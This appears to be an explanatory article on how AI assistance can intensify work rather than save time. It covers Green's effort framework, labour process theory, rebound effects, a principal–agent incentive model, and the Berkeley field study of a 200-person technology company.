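# Work intensification from AI assistance and how to measure it in firms

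## What work intensification is and how it differs from productivity

Work intensification is an increase in the physical or mental effort people put into each hour of work. Researchers have studied it for decades in factories, hospitals and offices, and AI has renewed interest in it because a tool can shorten a task while the workday stays the same length. For example, an AI assistant that drafts text might cut the time an analyst needs for a market report from four hours to two. She could finish her usual two reports by lunchtime, but she writes three, makes the charts a colleague used to make for her, and still leaves at six, more tired than before. Her employer sees three reports instead of two and concludes that AI has raised her productivity by half. Part of that increase probably does come from the tool, but part may come from her working harder, and nobody can tell how much from the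 number of reports alone.

Work intensity is how hard people work per hour, as distinct from how many hours they work. Green (1999), in *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, a study of British workers, calls the two intensive and extensive effort. Average weekly hours in Britain fell to 36 in 1981 and stayed near that level until the late 1990s, but intensity appears to have risen during the 1980s. In a survey of some 4,000 workers covering 1981 to 1986, 56% of those who compared their job with the one they had held five years earlier said it now took more effort, and only 8% said less. Green acknowledges that people may misremember how hard they once worked. Surveys that repeat the same questions years apart avoid that problem. *Working still harder* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2022) uses such surveys to document a sustained rise in British work intensity between 2001 and 2017, before AI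 chat assistants reached the office.

Average hours also need careful interpretation, because they can stay flat while individual people's hours change. Between 1983 and 1998, the share of British workers working at least 48 hours a week rose from 17% to 20%, while the share working under 20 hours rose from 10% to 14%. The two shifts largely cancelled out in Green's averages.

Scope is the range of tasks one person is responsible for. The analyst's scope widened when she took over the charts. Workload is the amount of work that others expect a person to finish in a given period, or that she expects of herself. The analyst's workload can grow while intensity stays level if she works later or a better tool handles the extra work.

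### Where extra output per hour comes from

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. These hours should include all the time people actually work, paid or unpaid, including overtime, according to the OECD's guide *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels*. A firm that uses contracted hours instead will count the output from an unpaid evening of prompting an AI as a productivity gain.

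Even with honest hours, the ratio mixes two things. A simple identity separates them:

output = hours × work intensity × efficiency

Dividing both sides by hours gives:

output per hour = work intensity × efficiency

Output per hour therefore rises when people work harder, even if nothing else changes. It also rises when better tools, more skill or better-organized work yield more from the same effort. Only this second kind of rise is an efficiency gain, meaning extra output from the same hours at the same work intensity. The analyst becomes more efficient when her AI assistant drafts a page she would otherwise have typed. When she gives up the slack in her afternoon to fit in a third report, the extra output comes from working more intensely.

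The identity simplifies a framework by Green, who writes a person's performance as α × β. Here α is what someone of that skill produces at a normal level of effort, and β is the person's actual effort divided by the normal level. A separate term, outside this product, covers how well the organisation turns individual performance into output. The efficiency term above combines skill, organisation and tools. Exertion, especially mental exertion, has no natural unit, but writing effort as a ratio removes the need for one. A firm can set each worker's intensity before the tool arrived at 1 and check whether it has since risen or fallen.

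In practice, a single change often affects several sources of output at once, such as skill and effort. Green's example is a factory worker who learns to repair his own machine. He gains a skill, and he also works more minutes of every hour because he no longer stands idle waiting for the mechanic. AI has a similar effect on an analyst who once had to wait for the data team. According to Green, teamwork can raise skill, effort and organisational efficiency together, so people can disagree about which of them produced the gain.

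Efficiency is also a residual, the part of output that hours and intensity don't explain, so any error in measuring intensity becomes an error in efficiency. A firm that leaves intensity out in effect assumes it stayed constant, and credits the tool with any extra effort by its employees. If the firm can estimate the change in intensity, it can divide it out. The OECD's *GDP per hour worked* similarly cautions that, in national figures, output per hour only partly reflects workers' capacities or the intensity of their effort, and depends heavily on capital, organisation and other inputs.

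It matters which term moved because an efficiency gain lasts as long as the tool works, while a gain from extra exertion lasts only as long as people can keep it up. Green argues that growth built on extra exertion is bound to limit itself, since getting more work out of each day brings diminishing returns. Tired people also make mistakes, so raising hours or intensity can lower efficiency a few months later.

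### Signs of a change

Outside a laboratory, managers and researchers cannot observe work intensity directly. They can observe only a few signs, some of which reflect something other than intensification.

| Sign | In the analyst's case | Is it intensification? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hours | She sends prompts after dinner | No. The hours term has risen, and the firm should report it separately |
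| Faster pace | She finishes more reports in an hour of work | Yes if she exerts herself more, no if the tool does the extra work |
| Wider scope | She makes her colleague's charts | Not by itself. It becomes so if the new tasks crowd the same hours or take more concentration than the old ones |
| Several tasks at once | She edits one report while the assistant drafts another | Usually, because switching between them takes mental effort |
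| Fewer pauses | She works through the idle minutes before a meeting | Yes |

Laura Counts reports that a field study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found all five together at a US technology company with 200 employees.

A faster pace is the sign of work intensification most likely to mislead. Before AI, someone who finished twice as many reports in a day was very likely working harder or had become much better at the job. With an assistant that writes drafts, a worker can finish twice as many with the same effort or less. A rise in tasks completed per hour is therefore weak evidence of intensification unless it comes with other signs, such as shorter pauses or workers saying they feel strained.

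Green uses "porosity" for the gaps in a working day when the body or mind rests. If the analyst fills a gap inside her working hours, intensity goes up, but if she works through a lunch break that never counted as working time, her hours go up and she also loses a rest. A few minutes' difference in when she types a prompt can therefore change which term of the identity it belongs to.

### How people use AI at work in late 2026

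*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of workers used AI for their job at least once a month, based on a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. A third of all workers used it that often and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Chat assistants, which answer one message at a time, are the most common tool. In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2025, more than six in ten employees who used AI at work used chatbots or virtual assistants, while 36% used writing and editing tools and 14% used coding assistants.

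Programmers have gone further and now use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. An agent may read a program's files, change them, run tests and return a result or a question. While it runs, the person who started it is free, and some use the time to start another. *New trend*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, describes people who run several agents at once on separate tasks.

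Using several agents was still a minority habit in the spring. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Asked about their set-up, 69% named a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% several that overlap or coordinate. Of those with several agents, 77% to 85% ran them every day, compared with 54% of those with one. Developers also vary in how much work they hand over. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), more than 15,000 professional developers estimated that agents wrote, on average, about 47% of their code unaided. Only about 22% put the share above 80%.

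Much of the evidence on AI and workload comes from software firms, because their tools keep dated records of nearly everything programmers do. The smallest unit in those records is the commit, a saved change to one or more files, stored with its author and time. A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for colleagues to review and, if they accept it, merge into the main version of the program. GitHub, where many firms keep their code, defines these terms in its glossary. A release is a version of the program that the firm makes available to users, and it may contain hundreds of merged pull requests.

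The choice among these units determines what "output" means in the identity. A developer or an agent can save the same work as one commit or as ten, so a rise in commits may reflect only a change of habit. Pull requests are more reliable because a colleague has to accept them, though they also vary in size. Releases are closest to what customers receive, but a firm makes few of them and each depends on many people, so it is hard to infer much from them about any one person's day.

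### Three hard cases

Even if the analyst enjoys the new pace, she has intensified her work if she exerts herself more in each hour, because the definition refers to exertion, whether or not she minds it. The identity must include effort she gives gladly, because the extra output disappears if she slows down. Enjoyment is also a poor guide to whether she can keep up the pace. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes months of running agents on many projects, with more than 50 threads open on some days. He loved it, but at the end of the week he was too drained to play a strategy game. This is one man's account, though Counts reports a similar contrast among the Berkeley study's interviewees.

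Green's concept of "permanent effort" is a better test than mood. He defines it as the effort a person can devote to work without damage to physical or mental health, and he notes that this depends on the period considered. Teachers work very hard in term and recover in the holidays, so their effort should be judged over a whole year. A firm that surveys its staff six weeks after introducing an AI tool may record their initial excitement but miss later effects.

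Now suppose that AI takes over the analyst's easy tasks. She used to spend half the day formatting tables and half interpreting the figures, and now she interprets figures all day. She types no faster and takes the same breaks, and no single task has become harder, but her average hour is more demanding. If she rates formatting at 2 on a ten-point scale of mental effort and interpretation at 6, her average has risen from 4 to 6. This rise in average cognitive load, the mental demand that a task places on attention and memory, is intensification proper, and it may not show up in any of the five signs.

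Her total effort depends on her hours as well as on the intensity of her work. On her scale, eight hours at the old average come to 32 units of effort. If she could go home after five hours at the new average, her work would be more intense, but her total effort would be lower, at 30 units. Her total would exceed the old day's after about five hours and twenty minutes, and would reach 48 units in a full eight hours.

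AI appears to change how some people spend their workday without making it harder. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports from a Gallup survey that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, and that most of them notice no change in mental effort.

In the last case, a programmer gives an agent a task that takes twenty minutes, and waits. Her intensity depends on what she does in the meantime. If she looks out of the window, the wait is a break and her intensity falls. If she watches the screen in case something goes wrong, she is working, though perhaps lightly. If she answers email or starts a second agent, she fills the gap as Green's factory hand did, and her intensity rises.

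Starting more agents also means more switching between problems. In *AI Promised Less Work. I Have Never Worked More*, a technology executive's account of his own year, Ioannou (2026) recalls that a normal week used to have two or three serious tasks, which he could take one at a time. He now runs several agents at once. None needs his constant attention, but each eventually returns with a question or a change to approve, and he has to recall a different problem before he can answer.

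When a person runs enough AI agents, the agents end up waiting for the person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied its own staff and found that agents were waiting for a person's input during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. By August 2026 the company's agents were logging six hours of work for every hour worked by a human. Few firms use AI as heavily, and neither figure measures how hard people were working. An agent can be waiting because its user is busy with four others, or because she is in a meeting or at lunch. Anyone who uses such records to look for intensification has to separate the agents' activity from the person's.

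## Why time saved by a tool can turn into more work

If an AI assistant saves an analyst two hours on each market report, she could go home early, take longer over the next report or start an extra one. The four main explanations for why saved time so often goes into more work differ on who decides how to use it and why. A firm can check its own records for the differences in what they predict. All four predate AI chat assistants, and most of the evidence for them comes from factories, kitchens and office computers.

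### Labour process theory

An employment contract usually fixes pay and hours but leaves open how much work the employee will do in those hours. Labour process theory, a school of sociology with Marxist roots, starts from this observation. Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that an employer buys labour-power, a person's capacity to work, and must then get actual work out of it. An employer pays an analyst as much for a minute of rest as for a minute of writing, and so has a reason to fill whatever time a tool frees.

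Marx quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who doubted that mechanical inventions had "lightened the day's toil of any human being", and replies that factory owners installed machinery to make goods cheaper, not to lighten work. Once English law shortened the factory day, owners could no longer get more work by lengthening it, so they ran the machines faster and gave each worker more of them to tend. The shorter day also left workers with more strength for each hour. Marx describes mills that cut an hour from the day and still got the same output for the same wages, while saving an hour's coal and gas. A firm that gives its staff Friday afternoons off because of AI might similarly find that work intensifies as hours fall. Marx treats the length of the day, the intensity of labour and its productiveness as three separate variables, much as the identity for output does.

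Harry Braverman revived the theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which is mainly about control. As summarized in *The determinants of skills use and work pressure* (Felstead, Gallie and colleagues, 2016), Braverman held that managers use new technology to take the "brain work" away from the shopfloor. They can then tell workers what to do, how to do it and how fast. Workers who no longer understand the whole job are also less able to argue that it takes longer than the schedule allows.

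Critics accuse Braverman of leaving out the workers, who resist, bargain and find ways around the rules. They add that close control is only one way to manage, and that employers often get more from skilled staff by trusting them. Survey evidence also counts against his claim that technology strips jobs of skill. Felstead and colleagues used interviews with 908 British employees in 2012 and again in 2014, and compared each person's answers over time so that lasting differences in temperament could not distort the result. People whose jobs came to rely more on computers said the work now took more skill, the opposite of what Braverman expected. But they also said it required more effort, as he had predicted, and exhaustion rose where computers spread through the workplace as a whole.

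The sociologist Michael Burawoy asked why workers try as hard as they do when nobody is forcing them. For *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he worked as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago, where operators earned a bonus for beating a quota. They treated this as a game called "making out". It relieved the boredom and won them respect, and no foreman had to tell them to hurry. They also limited their output, because beating the quota by too much gave management a reason to raise it. A programmer who starts a fifth AI agent for the satisfaction of keeping them all busy is playing a similar game.

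If labour process theory is right, a firm that introduces AI should see managers tighten targets and deadlines soon afterwards. Idle minutes should disappear fastest among staff who have little power to refuse, and pay should lag behind the extra effort. Judging by Burawoy's operators, employees who expect management to raise their targets will also keep quiet about some of the time they save. A firm could check this by comparing the time savings employees report in an anonymous survey with those they report to their managers.

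Employers' power alone doesn't fully explain intensification, because pay rose too. Green (2000) observes in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* that real wages increased in most of Europe as work became harder. If workers had only lost bargaining power, they should have been working harder for less. The theory also struggles to explain intensification among people who have no employer, such as a freelancer who runs AI agents late into the night. Burawoy's games can account for her, but a theory that explains both forced and willing effort is hard to prove wrong.

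Workers' bargaining power still seems to affect how hard they work. *The intensification of work in Europe* (Green and McIntosh, 2001) found that effort rose faster in the 1990s in countries where union membership had fallen most.

### Effort-biased technical change

Green's own explanation is that a technology can be effort-biased, meaning it raises the output of people who work hard by more than it raises the output of people who don't. This explanation does not depend on a struggle between employers and workers. Suppose two analysts both lose much of their week waiting for the data team. The harder-working one makes 11 charts and the other makes 10. Then an AI assistant starts fetching the data in seconds, and they make 16 and 12. The extra effort now yields four more charts instead of one. Their employer has more reason to look for hard workers and pay them well, and each analyst has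 more reason to work hard.

The technology has this effect mainly by removing gaps in the flow of work. In a call centre, software puts through the next call as soon as the last one ends, so an operator willing to talk all day can do so. Green also describes a Japanese factory with signal lights at each workstation. A green light meant that the worker had time to spare, and a red light stopped the line. Managers preferred amber, which meant that the worker was close to full capacity. Laptops and mobile phones had a similar effect outside the office. People could now finish work on a train, so an hour spent looking out of the window meant giving up more work than before.

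Green's "washing-up syndrome" applies particularly well to AI. Just as a child who keeps breaking plates is soon excused from washing up, employees who can do only one kind of work get a rest whenever that work runs out. Once an analyst can make charts with an AI assistant, her manager can give her charts to make on a slow afternoon. Green also points out that hard workers speed each other up. Email is most useful to someone whose correspondents answer quickly, and the quick answers bring more work.

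A firm should then see work intensity rise even if managers don't change targets. The increase should be largest among people who used to wait for others or who can now work from anywhere. The gap in output between hard-working and easy-going staff should also widen.

The British evidence is fairly consistent, though none of it is conclusive. In a revised paper under the same title, Green (2002) used a 1998 survey in which managers at 1,934 workplaces judged whether people there worked harder than five years earlier. Forty per cent said effort had gone up a lot. Large increases were more common where management had brought in new technology and working methods, or could move people between tasks more easily. Green estimated that, in workplaces with fewer than 100 staff, the share reporting a large increase would have been 23% if none had made such changes and 51% if all had. The declining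 role of unions in setting pay made almost no difference, partly because only 5% of workplaces reported a decline over those years.

Green acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. Managers judged other people's effort from memory, and where a workers' representative answered the same question, the answers correlated only weakly with the managers' (0.10). The survey also cannot separate technology that increases the return to hard work from technology that helps managers watch and direct people, so a labour process theorist could accept the same figures but explain them differently.

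Green and colleagues followed groups of workers, defined by occupation and industry, from 2001 to 2017, and could account for 51% of the rise in work intensity. That share combines the effects of effort-biased technology, effort-biased changes in organisation, a growing need to learn new things, and the spread of self-employment, so not all of it can be credited to computers.

Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla's *Trends in Effort at Work in the UK* uses diaries in which full-time workers recorded a whole day, rather than asking people how hard they work. It counts the time spent on meals, rest and other non-work activities between starting and finishing work. This time fell from about 82 minutes a day in the 1980s to 70 minutes in the 2010s. The number of breaks fell from 1.69 to 1.31 a day, and people worked about 35 minutes longer before taking one. Breaks declined most in routine occupations.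 Office clerks used to take more breaks than managers of small firms, but by 2015 they took slightly fewer.

Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla also report that workers took less time off during the day in periods when more employees said their workplace had new computerised equipment. Workers took more time off in periods when unions and permanent contracts were more common. This evidence is weaker than the diary evidence because each of the three variables has only five values, one national average per period, so anything else that changed steadily over the same decades could produce the same pattern. Gimenez-Nadal and Sevilla also had no data on monitoring, so they cannot say how much of the change came from closer supervision.

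The panel that Felstead and colleagues followed is better for telling these explanations apart, because it distinguishes the effort a job requires from the effort people choose to add. Braverman's account implies that required effort rises. Green's account, in which technology makes hard work more rewarding, implies that people should also volunteer more effort. Both kinds of effort rose as jobs became more computerised, which favours Green over Braverman but also fits Burawoy's account of operators who treat their work as a game.

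The most serious counter-evidence comes from Menon, Salvatori and Zwysen (2020), whose *The Effect of Computer Use on Work Discretion and Work Intensity* covers the 15 countries that made up the European Union before 2004. In those countries, the share of workers using computers rose from 40% to more than 60% between 1995 and 2015. In the working-paper version, *The effect of computer use on job quality*, they compare changes within the same occupation and country, and find that computers gave people noticeably more say over their work but had little or no effect on its intensity. They conclude that work became slightly more intense in spite of computers. Green and McIntosh had found that people in computer-heavy jobs worked harder, but such jobs may differ in many other ways. They also found that effort rose fastest in Britain and hardly at all in western Germany, Denmark and Greece. Since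 computers were spreading in all of these countries, the British results may be due as much to British workplaces as to the technology.

AI also may not be effort-biased in Green's sense, meaning that it may not increase what workers gain from extra effort. If an assistant writes a decent report for anyone who asks, the easy-going analyst may catch up with the hard-working one, and extra effort will make less difference than it did. A firm can check whether the gap between them has widened or narrowed since the tool arrived, but it needs to account for differences in skill.

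### Rebound

The third explanation is that when a task takes less time, people ask for more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironworks had learned to make a ton of iron with less than a third of the coal they had once needed, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because iron became cheaper and had many more buyers.

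In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues that something similar happened in the home, where appliances saved labour without giving housewives much free time. The cast-iron stove burned less wood, but this mostly saved work for the men who chopped it. The stove also let housewives cook several dishes at once, and families came to expect them. With washing machines, some households began doing laundry they had previously sent out, and people changed their clothes more often. So standards rose, and housewives took on work that others had done. Both changes have also affected the analyst, whose clients now expect charts in every report and whose colleague no longer makes them.

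Time-use studies support Cowan up to a point. *Time Spent in Housework* (Joann Vanek, 1974) found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Valerie Ramey, 2009) covered all women of prime working age, including those with jobs. Their housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the whole period. Women did save time, but slowly, and partly because men took on some of the work.

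In a firm, rebound is the share of an expected time saving that people use up by doing more work:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week, doing 10 tasks that take 4 hours each. AI cuts each task to 3 hours. If she still did 10 tasks, she would need 30 hours, so the expected saving is 10 hours.

| Tasks per week | Hours needed | Actual saving | Rebound |
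|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 hours | 0% |
| 12 | 36 | 4 hours | 60% |
| 14 | 42 | −2 hours | 120% |

With 12 tasks she still gains four hours. With 14 she works longer than she did before she had the tool.

Total time is the number of tasks multiplied by the time per task. If the time per task falls by 1%, total time falls only if the number of tasks rises by less than 1%. In economists' terms, the elasticity of the number of tasks with respect to the time per task must be below 1 in absolute value. For a cut as large as this one, it is easier to compare ratios. Each task used to take 4/3 as long as it does now, so her total hours fall if the number of tasks grows by less than a third, to no more than 13.

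Employees may work no harder than before even when the rebound is 100%, since the tool may account for all the extra output. Rebound becomes intensification when the work requires more time than is available. If the employee takes on 14 tasks that require 42 hours and her week stays at 40, she has to work 5% more intensely.

The rebound in work is likely to be largest where people have always wanted more than they could get, such as data analyses, software features or extra versions of a design. There is likely to be almost none in payroll, which has to run once a month however quickly it gets done. Many of the added tasks will be worth less than the old ones, since nobody thought them worth doing when they took longer.

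This calculation is flawed because it attributes all the growth in tasks to the tool. Scotland's ironworks, for example, also grew because they had railways to supply. Suppose the employee's firm won new clients for reasons unrelated to AI, and she would have had 12 tasks a week in any case. They would have taken 48 hours without AI but take 36 with it, so the tool saves her 12 hours a week. Yet a comparison with her old workload still shows a rebound of 60%. To measure rebound properly, a firm needs to know how many tasks people would have had without the tool.

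### The incentive model

Economists also have a formal model of how much effort an employee will choose to put in, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to AI and tests it on American time diaries. Effort in that paper means working time, but the mathematics applies equally well to intensity.

The employer can see output but not effort, and output depends partly on luck. Effort is e, each additional unit of effort produces m units of output, and the variance of the luck, or noise, is σ². The employee receives a fixed salary plus a share β of her output. In many offices, β represents the prospect of a bonus or promotion.

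Effort costs her ½ce², where c measures how quickly it becomes unpleasant. One more unit of effort then earns her βm and costs her ce. She stops where the two are equal:

e = βm/c

A larger share makes her work harder, but it also makes her income depend more on luck. If r is her dislike of risk, the employer has to pay her an extra ½rβ²σ² to accept it. The employer therefore chooses the β that makes the value of her output, less the costs of effort and risk, as large as possible. That value is me − ½ce² − ½rβ²σ². Substituting βm/c for e and solving for the best share gives:

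β = m²/(m² + rcσ²)

The table starts with every parameter equal to 1 and then changes one or two at a time.

| What changes | Share β | Effort e |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| m rises to 1.2, and the employer leaves the share alone | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| m rises to 1.2, and the employer resets the share | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Noise σ² halves | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| m rises to 1.2 and noise halves | 0.74 | 0.89 |
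| m falls to 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Noise σ² doubles | 0.33 | 0.33 |

AI can raise effort in two ways. First, it can make each unit of effort more productive, so that working harder pays better, which also gives the employer a reason to strengthen the reward. Jiang and colleagues use a simpler formula for β that omits m, and under that formula effort rises only to 0.60. Second, AI can help an employer tell effort from luck, for example by comparing each person's results with those of similar colleagues. The employer can then tie pay more closely to output without exposing people to as much risk.

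The last two rows show that AI can also reduce effort. The incentive to work harder depends on m, the output from additional effort, which may fall while average output rises. If the assistant produces a good report whether or not the analyst spends another hour on it, m has fallen and she has less reason to spend that hour. Output may also become a noisier measure of her effort, because a manager who receives an excellent report no longer knows how much of it she wrote.

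In the basic model, the employer pays just enough to keep the employee from leaving. Her pay compensates her for the extra effort but leaves her no better off, and the employer keeps the gain. If a better offer elsewhere gave her more bargaining power, her salary would rise but her effort would stay the same, because the model assumes that people don't want more leisure as they grow richer. That assumption simplifies the algebra but is not very realistic.

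A freelancer who keeps everything she earns can end up working less when AI makes her more productive, if she enjoys her income more when she has time to spend it. Jiang and colleagues suggest a utility function for such preferences. If it gives income and leisure equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, she does best to work a fraction 1/(1 + √m) of her available time, where m is her productivity relative to its level before AI. When AI raises m from 1 to 1.2, that fraction falls from 50% to about 48%, because she can now afford more free time and values it more than the extra income. Economists call this the income effect.

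The income effect leads an employee to work less only if enough of the gain reaches her, so her bargaining power matters. If she has few other employers to choose from, her employer can keep most of the gain. If her employer faces strong competition, customers may get most of it through lower prices, leaving little for her to bargain over. In both cases she has a stronger incentive to work and little extra wealth to offset it.

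If the model is right, effort should rise most among employees whose pay or promotion depends on measured output, especially after the firm starts using AI to measure it. Better measurement should not affect the self-employed, who have no employer to watch them. Employees who can easily find another job should take more of the benefit as free time.

The model fits some offices poorly. Many salaried employees' pay depends only loosely on their output, and few firms change their bonus schemes when they buy new software. The model also allows for only one kind of effort. In a later paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom showed that when employers can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. A firm that counts AI-assisted pull requests may get more of them because its programmers spend less time helping colleagues,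 and their total effort may be unchanged.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one firm at once, and any of them could explain the analyst's third report. Knowing which matters most helps because the remedies differ. If managers raised her quota, they can lower it. If clients keep asking for more, a lower quota will only lengthen the queue, and the firm has to limit the requests it accepts or charge for them. If she is chasing a promotion, neither step will do much until the firm changes what it rewards.

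| Explanation | What sets off the extra work | Where it should be greatest | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour process | Managers raise targets or tighten control, or staff make a game of beating a quota | Among staff with little power to refuse | Staff with strong bargaining power, who face no new targets, step up just as much |
| Effort-biased technical change | Hard work yields more than it used to | Among people who used to wait for others or can now work anywhere | The gap in output between hard-working and easy-going staff narrows |
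| Rebound | Quicker tasks attract more requests | Where people always wanted more than they could get | Requests grow just as fast for tasks that AI did not speed up |
| Incentive model | Effort pays better, or the employer can measure it better | Where pay or promotion depends on measured output and workers keep little of the gain | Effort rises equally among staff whose rewards do not depend on output |

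## Observing the work inside a firm

Each of the four explanations predicts extra work in a particular place, but a firm can look for that work only if it knows what form the work takes. It should therefore observe people at work before deciding what to count. Suppose a software firm counts merged pull requests and surveys its staff about their hours. A designer builds a small feature with an AI assistant, and an engineer spends an hour explaining to her how to repair it. The firm credits the designer with a pull request but has no record of the engineer's hour of help. The designer also types a few prompts over lunch but leaves that time out of the survey because it didn't feel like work. An observer would notice both, and the firm could then find a way to measure each.

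### The Berkeley study

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), an article in Harvard Business Review, reports on the field study that Counts describes. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, researchers at Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025 they observed work in person two days a week and followed the company's internal communication channels. They also held more than 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Ye told Counts that they had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. She noticed a pattern in people's effort only after spending time with them, sitting in on meetings and watching how they moved between tasks.

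Ranganathan and Ye found three forms of extra work. The first was that people took on a wider range of tasks. Product managers and designers began writing code, researchers took on engineering tasks, and people across the company attempted jobs they would once have outsourced, postponed or avoided. Staff called this "just trying things", but the experiments added up, and Ranganathan and Ye believe that staff absorbed work that might once have justified hiring someone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, which is consistent with this. But a firm may also hire less because AI does the work, so slower hiring doesn't prove that existing staff are doing more.

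People also worked during breaks and in the evenings. They prompted AI at lunch, in meetings and while waiting for a file to load, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than starting a task. Some realized only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Ranganathan and Ye count all of this as intensification, although the evening prompts should be counted as longer working hours.

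The third form was working on several tasks at once. Programmers wrote code by hand while an AI generated another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived long-postponed tasks because AI could work on them in the background. They felt they had a partner, but they also kept switching attention, checking output and adding to their open tasks. In a blog post about the article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he often has two or three projects running in parallel, and that an hour or two of this uses up nearly all his mental energy for the day. This form may well be more common now than in 2025, since the share of respondents to Stack Overflow's surveys who use agents at work almost doubled in the year to April 2026.

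### The feedback loop and the specialists

Ranganathan and Ye think these habits reinforce one another. AI speeds up some tasks, so people come to expect speed. To keep up, workers rely on AI more, which leads them to attempt a wider range of tasks and fit more work into the same day. Managers don't have to ask for this, because workers see how much their colleagues get done and the faster pace becomes normal. One engineer, who had expected to save time and work less, told the researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more."

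The loop is the least certain part of Ranganathan and Ye's account. It implies that workload keeps growing, but people would feel just as busy if their workload had jumped once when the tools arrived and then levelled off. Ranganathan and Ye publish no series of dated measurements that could distinguish the two. A firm would need one, such as the number of days colleagues allowed for the same kind of request in April, August and December.

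Their evidence on specialists is more concrete. As other people began writing code, engineers spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding AI-assisted work. They coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding" (describing the software they want and letting an AI write the code) and finished pull requests that others had left incomplete. Much of this help happened in Slack messages and quick conversations at someone's desk, so a firm that measures only formal code review would miss part of it.

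Whether such help adds to an engineer's workload depends on how much of it people need. Suppose she would take four hours to build a feature herself and takes two to correct a designer's AI-written version. She saves two hours if she corrects one feature instead of building it. But if the designers used to ask her for one feature and now bring her three they wrote with AI, she spends six hours correcting instead of four hours building.

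AI can also take work away from specialists. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Respondents now took many questions to Claude first, and one said that junior people came with questions less often. Some regretted the loss of contact, but the experts had fewer interruptions.

### How far the findings reach

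The Berkeley study is good evidence that these forms of extra work exist and can arise without an order from management, but it gives little idea of how common they are. Two days a week for eight months is about 70 days of observation, or about a third of a day per person if one observer had divided the time equally among the company's 200 employees. The researchers interviewed far fewer people than that, although Willison calls it a study of 200 employees. They could not watch anyone prompting at home, so the evidence on evenings comes mainly from what people told them. The article describes no observation from before the tools arrived, so comparisons with the past rely on memory.

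Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, so they cannot say how much busier the company would have become without AI. It may have won customers or lost staff in those eight months. Since nobody had to use AI, the heaviest users were probably enthusiasts, who might have taken on extra projects with any promising new tool.

Ranganathan and Ye first published their findings in a management magazine and described the research as in progress. No full paper appears to have followed by early December 2026, so readers cannot check how they chose their interviewees or how many of them described lighter work. The title's claim that AI doesn't reduce work is too broad for evidence from one company. Kemp's Gallup figures, in which most frequent AI users notice no change in mental effort, also suggest that the claim isn't a general rule.

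Anthropic's survey of its own staff supports the claim that AI assistance expands the scope of work. On average, respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Examples included interactive data dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs that people had put off. For most kinds of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. But Anthropic could not tell whether the time saved went into more engineering, checking Claude's output or life outside work, so the survey doesn't show that anyone worked harder. It also relies on self-reported gains from employees of the company that sells Claude.

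### The proposed remedies

Ranganathan and Ye doubt that a company can solve the problem by asking employees to restrain themselves. They want firms to adopt an "AI practice", a set of shared norms about how to use AI, when to stop and how far work should expand. One part is the intentional pause. For example, before finalizing a major decision, a team would have to state one argument against it and one link to the company's goals. Another part is sequencing, in which teams hold non-urgent notifications until a natural break and protect some periods from interruption. The last is "human grounding", or time set aside for check-ins and conversation, because someone who works mostly with an AI hears fewer points of view.

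Ranganathan and Ye predict that pauses would not slow work overall and that sequencing would maintain a team's output, but they report no test of any of these remedies. Sequencing follows most directly from what they observed, since people who see fewer notifications should switch tasks less often. However, none of the specific measures limits how much work people take on. If the main cause is rebound, a team that batches its notifications may feel calmer but still have just as many reports to finish. A firm could test one measure in a few teams first, tracking both the number of open tasks and how people feel.

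### Long hours at AI companies

Some of the most extreme accounts of overwork come from the companies that build AI. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026) describes a BBC report, for which the BBC spoke to current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes that took more than 90 hours a week. A former OpenAI employee said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. Employees also said that AI had not reduced how much work their companies expected. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

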